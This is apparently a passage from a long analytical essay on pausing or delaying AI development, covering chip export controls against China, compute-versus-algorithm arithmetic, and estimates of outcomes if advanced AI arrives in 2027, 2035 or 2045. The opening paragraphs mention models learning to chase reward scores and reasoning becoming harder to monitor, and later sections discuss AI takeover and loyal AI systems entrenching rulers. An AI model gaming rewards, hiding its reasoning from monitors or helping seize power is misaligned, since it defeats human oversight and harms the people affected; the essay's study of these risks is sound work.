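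Kaplan worries more about reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people wanted. If he is right, the safety advantage of human text could shrink even without a delay, because companies do more training by trial and error. He also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push them further toward this kind of training. A slowdown designed that way could then produce the less safe kind of system that Forethought fears from a long delay.

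The case for waiting is that nobody fully understands how large networks reach their answers, and researchers with more time might find a design that people can inspect. The current design may also be getting harder to monitor. Reasoning models write out much of their working, which lets people look for signs of bad intentions. But OpenAI has found that as pretraining improves, models can do more tasks without writing anything out, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, according to 机器之心. Kaplan answers that the AI systems doing the monitoring will improve as well.

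A delay of a year or two is probably too short for a new design to overtake the standard one. Ten years might be enough, but the new design would not replace the standard one just because it was easier to understand. Somebody would have to pay for large prototypes, and perhaps for new chips, while the existing design earned money. A new design would also bring back the Collingridge dilemma, since people would know least about its dangers while it was still easy to change. Forethought's worry and the hope for a more understandable design are both reasonable guesses about a system that doesn't exist, but the evidence for Forethought's worry is slightly better.

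### What builds up during a pause

Even if the design stays the same, a pause could change how suddenly new capabilities arrive. Suppose governments forbid companies to train any model more capable than today's best. Chip factories keep running, so data centres fill with more and faster chips. Researchers keep finding better methods and testing them in small experiments. Existing AI models can help them, since AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. When the ban ends, companies can use all the extra chips and new methods at once to train their first new model. That model may be far more capable than any before it, and people will have had no intermediate models to learn from.

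The size of this jump depends on how fast chips and methods improve. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less computing. To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and related each model's capability, C, to the number of operations in its training, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Within three families of Llama models, which kept the same methods but varied the amount of computing, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Slightly more than half of that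 gain came from the rise in b and would have happened with no extra computing.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with estimates running from no improvement to a factor of 50. Kaplan's article suggests that methods matter at least as much as the central estimate implies. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

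backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this would be bad news for any pause that relies on monitoring large training runs. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement covers most of the models but not all, so the strongest may have used more.

### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year. (Growth would be about 4.5-fold if it accounted for the part of the yearly gain that Ho and colleagues do not attribute to methods.) Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed sixfold each year. The frontier then advances in an ordinary year as if computing had grown 24-fold, and over two years as if it had grown 576-fold. The table gives the position at the end of a two-year pause, ignoring the months the first new training run would take.

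| What the pause stops | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Jump at the restart | Time lost against the old schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16× | 36× | 576× | None |
| Training, with research at half speed | 16× | 6× | 96× | About 7 months |
| Training and chip production | None | 36× | 36× | About 10 months |
| Training and research | 16× | None | 16× | About 14 months |
| All three | None | None | None | 2 years |

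If the pause stops only training, AI development later returns to where it would have been without the pause, like Friedman's plucked string. The world goes two years without better models and then gets two years of progress at once. Only the last row of the table describes a pure delay. In the rows between, stopping more activities postpones AI more and makes the jump smaller.

The results depend on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. If methods improved only twofold a year, a pause that also stopped chip production would delay AI by about 16 months instead of 10. If they improved twentyfold, the delay would be less than 8 months. Governments can therefore achieve less by controlling chips alone when more of the progress comes from methods.

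In practice the first row is too pessimistic about a pause, because research would probably slow down without large training runs. Many improvements work well only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. During a pause, researchers might see only the 10 percent and drop the method. If they kept it, the first large run after the pause could be better than anyone had predicted. Engineers would also need time to make much larger groups of chips work together, because training tends to fail in new ways as it grows.

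The third row probably understates the delay for a similar reason. Experiments use chips too, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A freeze on chip production would therefore slow the discovery of new methods.

Recent history offers a partial parallel. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that when the growth of pretraining stalled, companies found better ways to use the computing power they had, and for a time got comparable gains from reasoning at a tiny fraction of the cost. Pretraining then began growing rapidly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's models have improved at prediction about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

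This looks a little like a build-up and a release, but no rule had held OpenAI back, and its models' measured capabilities did not speed up nearly as much. Mowshowitz adds that Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured it. The episode is better evidence that developers can work around a shortage of one input than that AI would leap ahead after a pause.

A pause could be designed so that less capabilities research accumulates. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting all the computing that companies use to improve capabilities, including research experiments as well as large training runs. Companies could still use the rest of their chips for safety work. Ideas that need little computing would still accumulate, but slowly if researchers could not test them properly.

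Governments could also end a pause in stages. In the case shown in the first row, they could divide the 576-fold jump into four steps of about fivefold, each equal to six months of ordinary progress, and test the new models after each step. They would have to measure what the models could do, because a limit on the number of operations would not account for the 36-fold gain from methods. Each company would also have to believe that its rivals were following the same steps.

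By stopping chip production, governments could affect the design of the next leading system as well as the size of the jump. If only training stopped for two years, companies would then have 16 times as much computing power, most of it in chips that suit the present kind of network. They would want to use those chips, so the next leading system would almost certainly be another language model. If chip production stopped too, companies would have less new equipment to pay off, and a different design would have a somewhat better chance, whether or not it was safer.

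## Chip export controls: a delay imposed on one side

No government has yet stopped AI training or chip production everywhere, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, partly to slow Chinese AI. So far, Chinese models seem to have followed much the same course as American ones, several months behind. The controls have had a clearer effect on China's chip industry, which would matter most if the AI transition were delayed by ten years or more.

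### Four years of controls

Some controls cover finished AI chips, mostly Nvidia's. Others cover chipmaking equipment, above all photolithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon. The best of these use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019. An older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), can still make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

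American policy on chips has changed direction several times:

| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales to China of the best AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted more tools, and the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
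| January to May 2025 | Announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports, then scrapped them under a new president | Reversed |
| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allowed them again | Reversed |
| December 2025 | Said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese-owned firms need licences wherever their subsidiaries are | Tighter |
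| November 2026 | Required licences aimed at Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences in the 18 months before the May announcement, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though Trump administration officials disputed whether this gap had existed. The November rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the rule's full effect will not be visible until 2027.

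### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the gap at about eight months in April 2026, when DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5 had the previous August. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 appeared to be only about two months behind.

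Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, came closer to the US frontier. The independent blogger scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on another popular index, which gives more weight to coding and to work as an agent. British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the frontier at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

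Other estimates compare test scores and make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Small percentages can hide large differences, because the best models score nearly full marks on many older tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 34 points behind on a software test whose questions are not public.

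The gap, measured in months, has moved up and down without clearly growing. A pure delay would produce a steady lag, whereas a lasting reduction in China's rate of progress would have widened the gap every year. But Chinese developers were already behind in October 2022, so the controls may not have caused all of the lag, and they may have prevented China from catching up.

### How much of the gap is due to chips

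As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese factories cannot make up the difference soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The paper also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls.

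Chinese executives have mostly agreed that the shortage hurts. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

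A lack of money, rather than export controls, might explain why Chinese AI companies don't have enough chips. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A Chinese start-up with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips might still not be able to afford enough of them. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

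In the earlier example of a two-year pause, the frontier advanced each year as if computing power had grown 24-fold. At that pace, a developer with one-eleventh of its rival's computing power and equally good methods would be about nine months behind, which is close to the measured gap. The difference in computing power could therefore explain the whole gap, although the pace is very uncertain and Chinese developers have also had help from American models.

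### What Chinese companies did instead

Some Chinese companies kept using American chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. AEI reports that the chairman of a congressional committee said this would be the largest export control violation in American history. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the law covered sales of chips but not their remote use.

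Chinese developers also copied through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Like Gerschenkron's late starters, they saved time by learning from technology that others had already built. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and The Business Times reports that their safeguards are part of the reason the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November 2026 date for its next flagship model.

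Chinese developers also learned to do more with less computing power. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. In November 2026, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights and said it can match models three or four times as large. American companies have been improving their methods too, so only part of this progress can be a response to the controls. Anthropic argues that such improvements can't replace chips for long, because developers need computing power to discover them.

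DW (2026) links the chip shortage to another practice of Chinese companies, releasing "good enough" models whose weights anyone can download. This may be temporary, since Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. The weights already published will remain in circulation even if the companies stop releasing new ones.

The most lasting change may be in chipmaking tools. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy domestic lithography machines. The leading Chinese toolmaker, SMEE, built a prototype of a fairly basic machine in 2011 but sold almost none. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on such a machine in its factory. By 2025, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was testing a more advanced Chinese machine.

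Other domestic tools have spread faster. The memory maker YMTC got roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In Arthur's terms, the controls made chipmakers early adopters of inferior machines that they would not have chosen on merit. Toolmakers need such customers because most faults can be found and fixed only when a factory is making real chips.

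### Did the controls protect the lead or endanger it?

Anthropic argues that tighter controls would preserve the American lead in AI and let democracies set the rules for it. It describes two versions of 2028, the year by which it expects transformative AI. In one, the United States has stopped China from smuggling chips, using foreign data centres and distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, most of the world uses American AI, and the United States has more influence in safety negotiations with China.

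In the other version, American policymakers have not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster at home, sells cheap systems abroad and uses AI for repression and hacking. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favours a longer American lead, to allow more time to manage the risks.

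Chips alone would be hard-pressed to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the pace used above, a lead that long would require 24 to 576 times China's computing power, not 11 times. Anthropic expects the rest to come from ending distillation and from American models that help build their successors. Both are plausible, but the second is still a prediction. Anthropic also competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

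Critics argue that the controls pushed China to learn to do without American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to advance. Nvidia was losing sales in China, so he too had a stake. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main self-sufficiency programmes years before the controls, which is true. But SMEE's unsold machine suggests that government money was not enough while chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML. The controls probably hastened China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools, though the United States has not yet lost its lead as a result.

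The Chinese government considers the controls illegitimate and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, which makes sense if it cared more about building a domestic industry than about ending the shortage quickly. State media emphasise success. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), for example, puts the gap at about 3 percent.

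Chinese specialists are more worried. A group of prominent academics and chip executives called creating a Chinese ASML an urgent national matter. Even so, one of their suggested targets was only a trial production line for 7-nanometre chips, which Taiwan's TSMC began making in 2018. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. His company needs chips now, whereas a Chinese toolmaker benefits from the ban.

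### When China could make its own

China's main obstacles are lithography and memory production, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). SMIC has made Huawei's most advanced chips by pushing ASML's DUV machines beyond their intended limits, and American Affairs reports that the share of usable chips is often low. Domestic DUV machines would let China make more of these chips, and EUV machines would let it make better ones in large numbers.

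The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in June 2026 when each type would be in large-scale commercial use, assuming that China would take as long as the industry leaders had. For example, the first DUV research machine appeared in 1988 and TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips 30 years later, so a Chinese effort that began in 2002 would reach the same stage in 2032. The group also matched the best Chinese DUV prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML needed another 8 to 11 years, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

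| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's history as a guide (June 2026) | Mid-2030s; full range 2032 to 2038 | Late 2030s; full range 2037 to 2044 |
| UBS, a bank (September 2026) | High-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel, a chip analyst (March 2026) | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Beijing's own target | – | First chips by 2028 |

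These forecasts partly concern different events. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 14 years before TSMC used the technology for 7-nanometre chips, so UBS could be right about the machines and the AI Futures Project about the chips. ASML also had EUV machines for 13 years that could be called pre-commercial. China already has an EUV prototype, but it has not made a working chip, and Reuters' sources consider 2030 a more realistic date for that than 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

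China may be faster because it knows which approaches worked, can hire former ASML engineers and can take imported machines apart. But ASML's suppliers were already world leaders, whereas many of China's grew out of university projects. A shortage of a single part or chemical could hold up the whole machine.

News from July 2026 makes the earlier DUV dates slightly more likely. A state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. That is still few compared with the 180 that China imported in four years, and they will probably make less advanced chips, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese machines in the early 2030s now seems plausible, but EUV before the late 2030s would still be a surprise.

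### What waiting does to the lead

The forecasts suggest that whether waiting narrows the American lead depends on how long everyone waits. Huawei's output is expected to fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's in one year, so for now the gap in chip production is widening. The gap would start to narrow only when China could expand its factories without foreign machines.

Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power and doubles it every year. China's grows by half each year until domestic lithography works at scale, and then triples each year. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of China's:

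| Year | Chinese lithography works from 2030 | Chinese lithography works from 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2028 | 18 | 18 |
| 2030 | 32 | 32 |
| 2035 | 4 | 133 |
| 2040 | 0.5 | 18 |

The growth rates are invented, but they show why a two-year delay and a ten-year delay can have opposite effects. The US rate may be too high, because shortages of grid capacity and political opposition to data centres could slow growth well before 2035, in which case China would catch up sooner.

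The lead in months varies less than these multiples do. At the pace used earlier, four times the computing power gives a lead of about five months, ten times gives about nine, and 18 times gives about eleven.

### One side or both

If the United States alone stopped improving its models, chip production would hardly matter, because China could catch up before it had better lithography. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need about nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. This projection is longer than the gap measured retrospectively, and it is more useful for planning a pause.

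tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the answer depends on how much of China's ability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. During an American pause, Chinese developers could go on copying existing American models. Copying would help them draw level but would be much less help in moving ahead. If half of their progress came from American sources, and the United States cut these off, catching up would take 18 to 22 months instead of nine to eleven.

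If the United States and China both stopped training AI models but kept making chips, neither would overtake the other during the pause, though the order could change once training resumed. After a two-year pause, American companies would probably have a larger advantage in computing power than before. After ten or fifteen years, China might have the advantage and could lead the transition instead. An agreement that also stopped chip production would preserve the American advantage, which gives China a reason to refuse it or to ask for chips in return.

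A long delay would also require the controls to last. Keeping them until 2036 would require the US government to cooperate through at least two more presidential terms, and the Dutch government to cooperate throughout. In 2025 alone, the US government reversed itself twice on which chips it would restrict, then said it would allow sales of a more powerful chip.

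## What the outcome might be if AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045

A delay of ten years or more could put China in the lead when the AI transition comes. Britain's lead in manufacturing faded, but several researchers argue that advanced AI could remove the forces that wore down earlier powers, so whoever leads this transition might shape the world for a very long time. Two of them have tried to estimate how good the outcome would be if AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

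### Why earlier outcomes did not last

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in, a sharp narrowing of the outcomes that remain likely, from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They avoid Ord's earlier definition, a state in which change is almost impossible, because it is hard to say what is possible for beings designed not to want a change. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and is still open to argument.

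They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They then ask what has brought governments down in the past, and whether it still would:

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | How AGI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Spain's conquest of the Aztec empire | One power, or an agreed world institution, dominates everywhere |
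| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China | Rulers live far longer, or AI systems that never age do their work |
| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | The dominant power is too far ahead for an invention to overturn it |
| Rebellion | Coups that the army joined or failed to stop | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

A regime would probably need to deal with all four. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and his colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, because most lose power for some other reason first.

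Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not predict that anyone will. They are confident that such an institution could store its goals accurately and defend itself, but less sure that its AI systems would keep the same goals while learning new things.

### How people could make an outcome last

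MacAskill's Forethought essay on path dependence describes several ways this could happen. In one, AI enforces an institution, such as the constitution described earlier, and stored copies of the original system check its successors.

Copying protects such a system well against random damage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, and trusts the majority. The majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000, or about once in 100,000 if there are five copies. Copying does not protect against a mistake in the original, because every copy would share it.

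MacAskill thinks lock-in doesn't require a single world power. A country could lock in its own institutions and later become dominant, or keep its share of power. Two countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do.

Rulers could also hold on to power by not dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the government, police and army with copies. Medicine that ended ageing would have a similar but weaker effect. It would also give rulers a selfish reason to entrench themselves, because they would live to enjoy the results.

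Rulers could also design their successors. Children have never reliably inherited their parents' values, and some moral progress may have depended on that. But most of the beings created after AGI will probably be AI systems, whose makers will choose their values. A dictator could create subjects who sincerely approve of him, and he would then have no need to spy on them. Moral progress could also stall without a dictator if everyone builds AI systems that share the moral opinions of the day.

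Concentrated power makes all of this easier because it removes rivals who might force a change. MacAskill adds that people who seize total power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. They would not need a perfect plan at the start, because a government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

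He estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, which is less than these examples suggest. That would shrink the standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the average, by only about 18 percent. The estimate is his personal judgement, not the result of a model.

### Do the effects wash out?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we cannot justifiably expect anything we do now to have a noticeable good influence a billion years from now. One of his reasons is that we cannot guess which actions are more likely to turn out well over so long a time. He applies this even to nuclear war and human extinction.

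MacAskill replies to people who accept part of this argument but make an exception for AI takeover. Like Barnett, he expects an AI that destroyed humanity to build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover a long-term disaster must judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance.

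This is a good answer to those people, but Schwitzgebel can refuse to make either comparison without contradicting himself. The mechanisms also explain how an effect could last better than they explain whether it would be good. Rulers who lived for a thousand years might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes in ways that no ruler with a normal lifespan could. Much of the case about delay does not depend on effects lasting a billion years. If whoever led the transition stayed in power for just a century, a modest improvement in the outcome would be enough to justify waiting a year.

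Another objection concerns how lock-in would begin. The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* applies if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* points out that the danger would then arise only after something close to world peace. MacAskill replies that the powers need not agree if one of them defeats or dominates the others. He expects AI to improve so fast once it takes over AI research that a small lead could become overwhelming. Lock-in by conquest or dominance therefore depends on that rate of improvement, which also matters when comparing the three dates.

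### Will technology take the same course whatever we do?

Other writers doubt that people have much choice. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

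Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

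They also explain why some technologies stalled. Countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops fits this pattern, since farmers could keep growing ordinary ones. Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They say its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little. This may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because a defender can say that any abandoned technology's benefits were too slow or too small.

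Allan Dafoe, who published an analysis of technological determinism in 2015 and now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, has a more careful version of the theory. He thinks military and economic competition narrows people's choices. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology only opens a door, and that competition "forces us through". A society can ignore an invention as long as its rivals do too. Once a rival gains an advantage from it, the society must adopt it or risk losing its resources to that rival.

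His clearest case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan largely gave up firearms for some 200 years. It could do this because it was an island, but that protection ended in 1853, when an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within about 15 years Japan had a new government determined to modernise.

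Dafoe suspects that claims of path dependence in technology are often overstated. The basic method for training neural networks wasn't practical until computers became cheap. By then many more people could experiment, so if nobody had already thought of the method, one of them would probably have found it. He reasons similarly about a safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop it, but he guesses that without them companies might have developed something similar about two years later, because they would have had trouble selling assistants that ignored instructions.

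There is good evidence that AI will be built if it is possible, and that a delay is unlikely to prevent it for ever. But Barnett and his co-authors infer from this that the course of civilisation is already roughly fixed, which is much harder to support. One of their own examples counts against it. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a civilisation that had independently developed irrigation, currency, bureaucracy and professional armies. The two societies had developed along broadly similar lines, but the Spanish were further ahead and conquered the other. Who ruled Mexico, and which religion its people followed, depended heavily on which society had advanced first.

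The telephone is a smaller example. It was coming in 1876 whatever Bell did, but the patent could have belonged to Gray.

Dafoe expects impersonal forces to explain the broad trends of history and people's decisions to explain more of the detail. He joined DeepMind partly because he believes that the ideas and character of a few individuals matter a great deal at critical moments, such as the arrival of AGI.

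His theory may also stop applying after the transition. It depends on no society being able to escape its rivals for long, but a power that had won decisively would have no rivals. Finnveden and his colleagues also cite the American fleet's visit to Japan, as an example of outside pressure that a dominant world institution would never face. Competition could therefore make AI nearly inevitable and then disappear, leaving the winner free to choose among many possible futures.

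Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to Barnett's group, argues that people can still make some technologies arrive before others. Kulveit, in another reply, objects that the group's essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. The competition Dafoe describes pushes countries to adopt a technology when they cannot trust one another to hold back, so a treaty they could reliably verify would weaken that pressure.

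### Four chances and three dates

In January 2026, Forethought published a rough estimate by Mia Taylor and MacAskill of how AI's arrival date affects the outcome. Taylor and MacAskill defined arrival as the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research and development.

If that happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to get there first. They expect the world to have hardly prepared and progress afterwards to be very fast. If it happens in 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might. People would have had nearly a decade to get used to AI like today's, and later progress would probably be slower. If it happens in 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead, and progress would probably be slower still.

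For each date they multiplied four probabilities. All of them assume that AI itself does not take over, and each assumes that the earlier dangers in the list have been avoided:

- No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources in roughly the next century.
- No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
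- Enough of the people in power have values that would lead them to good conclusions if they thought carefully.
- They do think carefully and strike fair bargains with people who disagree, instead of fixing their views too early or falling for corrupting ideas.

They treat a future as having almost no value unless it passes all four tests, which they acknowledge is too simple. They also set a fifth probability, that a future passing all four turns out close to the best possible, to 1 for every date. The products of the probabilities are therefore useful only for comparing dates.

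| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
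| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

These products come from multiplying each author's inputs. Taylor's printed product for 2045 is 0.14, but her inputs give about 0.157. With that correction, her product for 2035 is 75 percent higher than for 2045, rather than 93 percent. MacAskill's is 62 percent higher. On both authors' figures, 2035 still ranks first, 2027 second and 2045 third, though MacAskill's last two are almost tied.

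The year 2035 ranks first because the authors expect different dangers if AI arrives earlier or later. In 2027, very fast progress could let a small group seize power or hastily lock in the wrong values. For 2045, they worry more about China's lead, and Taylor also worries about AI-made ideas that change people's values in ways they would not have endorsed. War and pandemics barely affect the ranking, because the second row changes by only two or three percentage points.

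Most of the difference between the dates comes from the last two rows, which are also the least certain. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unsure about the fourth row. If Taylor had put good reflection at 55 percent in 2045, as she did for 2035, the product for 2045 would be 0.216, and 2045 would move ahead of 2027.

The fourth row covers only worlds that have already escaped takeover, tyranny and catastrophe. A society that did so in 2027, with little warning, would probably be unusually capable, and might also think well about its values. Escaping at a slower pace would be weaker evidence of such ability. Taylor therefore rates the 2027 survivors somewhat higher than she otherwise would, though still below those of 2035.

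Taylor and MacAskill agree much more on the order than on how hopeful to be. Taylor's products are about four to five times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill suspects that few people have values good enough to pass the third test. Their agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, since they worked on the estimate together and MacAskill credits one of his arguments to Taylor.

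### How much depends on China

Taylor explains her first row in enough detail for readers to reconstruct it. She considers the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it, and then the chance that a tiny group ends up controlling that country.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
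| The United States gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Extreme concentration if China does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration if the United States does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Total risk through China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Total risk through the United States | 19% | 6% | 2% |

The totals leave a 76 percent chance of avoiding extreme concentration if AI arrives in 2027, just under 80 percent if it arrives in 2035 and 73 percent if it arrives in 2045, close to the figures she used. With later arrival, American risk falls steeply and Chinese risk rises, and their sum is lowest in 2035.

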